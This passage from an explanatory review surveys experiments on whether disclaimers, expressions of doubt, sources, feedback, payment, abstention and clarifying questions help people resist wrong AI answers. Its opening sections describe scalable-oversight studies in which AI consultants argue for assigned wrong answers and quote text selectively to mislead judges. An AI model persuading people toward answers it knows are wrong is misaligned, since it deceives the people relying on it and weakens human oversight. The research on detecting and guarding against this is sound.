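Research on how to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors provides some evidence on what people do when they know an adviser's error rate. In a set-up called consultancy, researchers randomly assign an adviser one of two answers to argue for, so the adviser is wrong half the time. They mostly use consultancy as a baseline for debate, in which two advisers argue for opposite answers.

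Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced this set-up with human advisers in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Judges answered hard questions about science fiction stories they could not read, with help from a consultant who had read the story and could show them short quotations. The judges presumably knew the odds, because the same 19 people took turns as judges and advisers. Judges chose the right answer in 74% of consultancies and 84% of debates. When GPT-4 played the advisers, the researchers found no difference between the two formats.

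According to the earlier table, someone who learns that an adviser is right half the time should ignore which side the adviser takes. But the judges could still learn from the consultant's arguments and quotations. They started at close to 50% accuracy because they knew nothing about the stories, so the consultant's influence helped them overall. A warning that removed all of that influence would have returned them to guessing.

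People who already know something about a topic can become less accurate after talking to an AI. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people judge factual claims about COVID-19 before and after talking to a GPT-4o consultant. Accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancies, but rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debates. It is less clear, though, that these people knew the odds that the consultant was wrong.

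In the 223 consultancies where the AI argued against a person's first answer, people switched to the AI's answer 75% of the time when it was right and 51% of the time when it was wrong, so they could tell good advice from bad to some extent (d′ is about 0.65). But their first answers were right in 140 of these consultancies and wrong in only 83. They corrected about 62 wrong answers and gave up about 71 right ones, so their accuracy fell from 62.8% to 58.7%. They would have done better to ignore the AI, as the rule for two-way questions implies for anyone who is right more often than their adviser.

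The newest study also found no benefit from a single adviser. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5, a much more capable model than GPT-4, argue about little-known scientific and technological developments. About half of the judges began with a false belief about the general topic. Accuracy fell from 51.25% to 48.75% after consultancy with a single adviser, a difference of only about two people, and rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate.

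Excessive trust seems to explain only some of the mistakes people make with a single adviser. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) reports that human judges chose wrongly in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates, and classifies the causes. In 14 cases, a judge agreed with a wrong consultant that had offered no plausible evidence. In 74 cases, the judge failed to get the key evidence out of a wrong consultant, which often quoted the text selectively. A warning might have prevented many of the 14 mistakes, but in the other 74 even a very suspicious judge would have needed the missing passage.

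## What makes a warning more effective?

A company could change how often the notice "AI can make mistakes" appears, or have the chatbot express doubt about its own answers. It could also add sources, show people how often the system has been right, or withhold answers that are likely to be wrong. Researchers have tested most of these changes, but usually one at a time and without comparing them with the standard notice.

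### The same notice under every answer

People who see the same warning hundreds of times may stop noticing it, which psychologists call habituation. Or they may keep noticing it but trust the system more, because they take the admission of its limits as a sign of honesty. Varying the warning's appearance might reduce habituation, but it wouldn't help with readers who find the admission reassuring.

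Todkar argues that people get used to disclaimers and ignore them, and that disclaimers also seem honest, but the evidence for both claims is thin. For texts about AI, people rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.11 out of 5 when it appeared in a banner at the top, and at 3.12 when there was no disclaimer. Todkar sees this as a sign of banner blindness, the habit of ignoring anything that looks like a standard banner. But each person read only about ten texts, and the study did not vary how often they saw a disclaimer, so it could not test habituation. The evidence that disclaimers seem honest comes from written comments, including one from a participant who felt more confident because the AI seemed aware of its limitations. Todkar doesn't report whether people trusted the texts more with a disclaimer than without one.

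Some readers may find warnings reassuring, as Todkar's participant did, but this doesn't seem to be the usual reaction. If it were, warnings would tend to raise trust. The warnings Ibrahim and colleagues tested lowered it, as did the critical passage about AI in Spearing and colleagues' first experiment.

Better evidence of habituation comes from computer security. Anthony Vance and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, recorded people's brain activity and eye movements over a working week. Attention to repeated warnings declined, although it partly recovered between days. In a three-week field experiment, people also heeded privacy warnings on their phones less over time. The decline was smaller in both experiments when the warnings' appearance kept changing.

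People may stop noticing a chatbot's footnote even sooner than a warning they have to click, but nobody seems to have followed chatbot users for weeks to find out. A notice that keeps changing would be more distracting than a fixed one, and readers who noticed it still wouldn't know which answers to doubt.

### When the system expresses doubt

A system can also express doubt about particular answers. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *I'm Not Sure, But* with 404 people, who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could look things up online. One group worked without AI. The other three saw answers that Microsoft's Copilot had produced in July 2023. Half of those answers were wrong.

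One of these three groups saw answers with no expression of doubt. Another saw answers half of which began with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like". For the last group, half began with impersonal doubt, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers chose the doubtful answers at random, so they were no more likely to be wrong than the others.

First-person doubt reduced agreement with the AI from 80.9% to 74.8%. It also raised people's accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%, close to the 74.2% achieved without AI. Impersonal doubt had smaller effects, which were not statistically significant.

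An exploratory analysis separated the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as the AI. The first row shows how often they did so without seeing it, which makes it possible to calculate residual influence:

| | AI right | AI wrong | Residual influence of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78% | 35% | 0% |
| AI without doubt | 89% | 67% | 100% |
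| First-person group, doubtful answers | 89% | 48% | 40% |
| First-person group, other answers | 92% | 56% | 67% |
| Impersonal group, doubtful answers | 83% | 52% | 53% |
| Impersonal group, other answers | 95% | 67% | 101% |

These percentages are rough, but they suggest that first-person doubt about some answers made people warier of the others too. In the impersonal group, wrong answers without an expression of doubt kept all their influence. Participants' comments fit this pattern, as 20.7% of the first-person group mentioned limitations of the AI itself when asked why the system expressed doubt, compared with 7.4% of the impersonal group. However, the two wordings did not differ significantly in their effect on people's agreement with the AI or their accuracy.

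The expressions of doubt probably helped by making people check, since they were random and so couldn't show which answers were wrong. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own internet search for 34.1% of the answers that expressed doubt and 23.0% of the others. People who can't look up the answer might benefit much less.

First-person doubt also made people less willing to use the system. Their average rating was 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 when the system expressed no doubt. Impersonal doubt did not have this effect, so a company might prefer it even if it protects people less. Neither wording made people see the system as more trustworthy, which is further evidence that admitting uncertainty does not reassure most readers.

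The experiment is fairly old, and its AI was wrong far more often than most people would tolerate. A newer system might include expressions of doubt mainly in answers that are likely to be wrong, which should work better than random doubt. But a wrong answer worded confidently would give the reader no warning. Bo and colleagues later tried highlighting uncertain words, which reduced reliance on bad advice about logic but seemed to make people reject more good advice.

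### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Chatbots usually explain their answers, which might help readers spot mistakes or might just make the mistakes more convincing. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight hard factual questions with answers from a fictional AI system called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. Some came with a one-paragraph explanation, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither. The table shows how often people accepted the answers, with sensitivity (d′) calculated from these figures:

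| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
| With an explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 |

The first two values of d′ are negative because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers seemed more plausible than the right ones. Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Sources made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, as a good warning should.

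For a typical chatbot, the benefit of sources is probably smaller than the ten-point drop in the table. Chatbots already give explanations, and adding sources to an explanation reduced acceptance of wrong answers by about six points. People opened a source only about a quarter of the time. They were also more confident in their final answers when the AI's answer came with sources, even when the AI was wrong (5.43 out of 7, compared with 4.92 for the answer alone). The sources in this experiment were real and relevant. Poor ones could make an answer look credible without helping anyone check it.

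Some explanations contradicted the answers they were meant to support. One included the false claim that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contained a contradiction, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. The difference was significant, but the contradictions occurred naturally in only three of the twelve wrong explanations, so those questions may have been easier.

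If contradictions do help, a system could look for them and point them out to the reader. Unlike a general notice, this would direct her to a specific problem, more like the correction that, combined with an early warning, removed most of an AI article's influence.

### Trying the task first

People who have learned to do a task themselves might be better at spotting an AI system's mistakes. Vicente and Matute tested this in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), using an earlier version of their tissue sample task. In their third experiment, 197 people classified 40 samples alone and 40 with AI advice. Some started alone, and others started with the AI. The AI was always wrong about one kind of sample, in which the two colours of cell were split 60 to 40 in a particular direction.

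People who started alone misclassified only 7% of these samples. Their error rate rose to 37% when the AI began advising them, the same as for people who had its advice from the start. Practising the task first therefore gave no visible protection, even though about 81% of participants noticed that the AI made mistakes. People who started with the AI still misclassified 33% of these samples after the researchers turned it off.

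Practising a task is different from answering a particular question before seeing the AI's answer. Vicente and Matute's participants saw the AI's advice at the same time as each sample, so they had no answer of their own to compare it with. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested designs that forced people to think, including one that made them answer first. As a group, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the recommendation and an explanation straight away, but people disliked the designs that worked best.

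### Finding out whether the system was right

People who answer a question before consulting an AI can still be misled by it, even when their first answer is right and they are sure of it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI adviser or, in some groups, saw only a one-line hint. The third experiment had 420 participants.

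For the first four questions, the adviser was either always right or always wrong. Some participants learned the correct answer after each question, while others received no feedback. On the fifth question, the adviser always argued against an answer that the participant had got right and felt 95% sure of on average. These are the shares of people in the conversation groups who gave up their correct answer:

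| Adviser's record on the first four questions | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, the adviser's record made no significant difference. The instructions warned participants that the adviser "may not always be correct" and told them to think critically. Every participant received this warning, so its effect is unknown, but it wasn't enough to help people distinguish a reliable adviser from a useless one.

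Feedback gives people an idea of how often the system is wrong, which the standard notice does not. The drawback is that people who had seen that the adviser was reliable were easily misled when it made a mistake. Trusting an adviser with a good record is reasonable, but it makes the adviser's rare mistakes harder to resist.

Feedback also helped less when people were unsure of their own answers. In the first experiment, participants had little confidence in their answers to the fifth question, and 61% accepted the adviser's answer even after seeing it get four others wrong. In the second experiment, which gave no feedback, 89% accepted the answer of an adviser that had always been wrong, and 90% accepted that of one that had always been right. Afterwards, people rated the unreliable adviser as more often wrong (4.0 out of 7, compared with 3.0), so once again they had changed their opinion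 of the source but not how much they relied on it.

The patient is more like the people in these first two experiments, because she knows little about pancreatic enzymes. She may also wait months to learn whether the advice about fat was right, and even then she might not know whether her diet or the disease had changed her weight. A company could imitate the experiment's feedback by letting new users try a few questions from a field, showing them the AI's advice, and then revealing the correct answers. This would be useful only if the AI did about as well on the sample questions as on the ones people really ask.

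### Paying people to be accurate

People might also take more care if mistakes had consequences for them. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), 3,132 people in five experiments were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong, so that relying on it was a mistake.

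In the first two experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the time. When people could ask the AI, these rates fell to 6% and 3%. The third experiment also measured confidence. Without payment, access to AI raised confidence from 29.6 to 75.9, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%.

The last three experiments paid some people 10 cents for each correct answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one. Declining to answer cost nothing. In the first of these experiments, payment did not significantly change how often people declined. In the next, the researchers reminded people of the payment before every question. Among those who could ask the AI, the share of questions declined rose from 2% to 8%, but paid people without AI declined 41%. The results were similar when the AI's answers appeared automatically: the share rose from 1% to 7%.

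Payment made people less willing to ask the AI. In all three experiments, it also raised the share of correct answers among people with AI advice by five to seven percentage points. But these people were still far too willing to answer. In the experiment with reminders, paid participants who could ask the AI lost about 6 cents per question on average, so they would have done better by declining every question.

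These stakes were tiny, and the patient has far more to lose from a bad diet. But high stakes only make her want the right answer, and she still has to realise that the AI's answer may be wrong. None of these experiments combined payment with a warning, though the two together might work better than either alone.

### Lessons about how AI works

A company or school could teach people why AI systems make mistakes instead of relying on a one-line notice. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave some final-year high-school students a text on how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it properly. The students then solved maths puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong.

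Students adopted the wrong recommendations 52.1% of the time, and the text did not significantly reduce this. But students who had read it ignored more of the right recommendations. The text therefore seems to have made students more suspicious without helping them find the mistakes.

Orchinik and Rand's warning, which they also call an AI literacy intervention, reduced political persuasion, but suspecting a chatbot's motives won't help a student spot an error in a maths puzzle. A longer course on how to check answers might do better than a text, but this trial did not test one.

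### Withholding an answer

A warning leaves a wrong answer on the screen for the reader to discount. A system can instead decline to answer, which is called abstention. Suppose a system would get 80 out of 100 answers right, but it withholds 20, of which 12 would have been wrong. The reader loses 8 right answers, but 72 of the 80 she still sees are right, so accuracy rises from 80% to 90%. The benefit depends on how well the system predicts its own errors.

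Abstention could also change how people treat the answers they do see. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had 455 people make eight financial decisions with AI advice. Some participants knew in advance that the AI would advise only when it judged its input useful, and it withheld advice on two of their first six decisions. The researchers measured how often people switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions, when everyone received advice.

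Among the 115 people who rated their financial skills highest, abstention raised acceptance of the later advice from 38.2% to 53.3%. Among the others, acceptance fell from 73.4% to 68.1%, but this change was not significant. The difference between the groups was significant. Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that abstention saves self-rated experts the effort of repeatedly comparing the AI's advice with their own judgement.

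Another possible explanation is that abstention only avoided annoying people. On two decisions, the AI recommended a particular good option to participants in the comparison group even if they had already chosen an equally good one. Confident participants might have found this annoying and ignored the AI afterwards.

The AI's advice was always sound, so greater acceptance was harmless here. If a system declined to answer some questions but still answered others wrongly, the same effect could make its wrong answers more influential. Labelling only some AI images had a similar side effect.

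### Asking a question first

A chatbot can also ask about the user's needs before it answers. The patient might get better advice if the chatbot first asked whether she was losing weight. But Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Is That Clear?* that such questions can make people less careful. They gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip, each with several requirements to meet. Half answered two clarifying questions before seeing each of the AI's answers.

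Each person saw three answers, two of which broke one of the requirements. For example, an answer could respect someone's wish to have a professional install the smart lock but miss the one-week deadline for installing it. People who had answered clarifying questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time checking and accepted more answers unchanged, including faulty ones. They were especially likely to miss a mistake in a part of the decision that the questions had covered.

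This result is awkward for companies because better-informed answers can be more useful. Some of the extra acceptance may have been justified, since the answers reflected what people had just told the AI. But the preferences were no reason to accept broken requirements, which people could have spotted by rereading the instructions. Their general trust in AI did not change.

Other mistakes may be even harder to notice. In a pilot study with 21 people, six spotted a broken requirement, but only one spotted a statement that contradicted its source. A chatbot that asks clarifying questions might therefore also need to remind people to check its answer, though nobody seems to have tested clarifying questions and reminders together.

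### Which measures have the best evidence?

The measures below are listed roughly from strongest to weakest evidence that they protect people from wrong AI answers. For the last three, experiments found no protection or found that people became less careful.

| Measure | Evidence of protection | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt feedback | Large effect, repeated | A good record makes rare errors more persuasive |
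| Payment for accuracy | Small effect in three experiments | Expensive, and most of the AI's influence remains |
| First-person doubt | Moderate effect in one experiment | People want to use the system less |
| Links to sources | Modest effect in one experiment | People feel surer of wrong answers |
| Pointing out contradictions | One comparison that was not randomised | Many errors contain no contradiction |
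| Abstention | Removes withheld errors, but effect on the rest untested | Loses some right answers |
| Changing a notice's appearance | Works for security warnings, untested with chatbots | More distracting |
| A short lesson on how AI works | No significant protection in one trial | People reject more right answers |
| Practising the task alone | No visible protection in one experiment | Takes time |
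| Clarifying questions | More faulty answers accepted in one experiment | People check less |

Payment ranks above sources because its effect, though small, was consistent across three experiments. First-person doubt is harder to rank against sources. It seems to have reduced acceptance of wrong answers more, but the two experiments used different questions, and participants in the doubt experiment could search the internet freely.

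Disclosing an intent to persuade has been tested in larger experiments than anything in the table, but it applies only when a chatbot has that intent. It also hasn't been shown to help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

The patient can't easily benefit from the measure with the strongest evidence, because nobody will tell her straight away whether the advice about fat was right. Sources may be her most practical option. If the summary linked to a hospital's dietary advice and she opened the page, she could discover the error before she went shopping.
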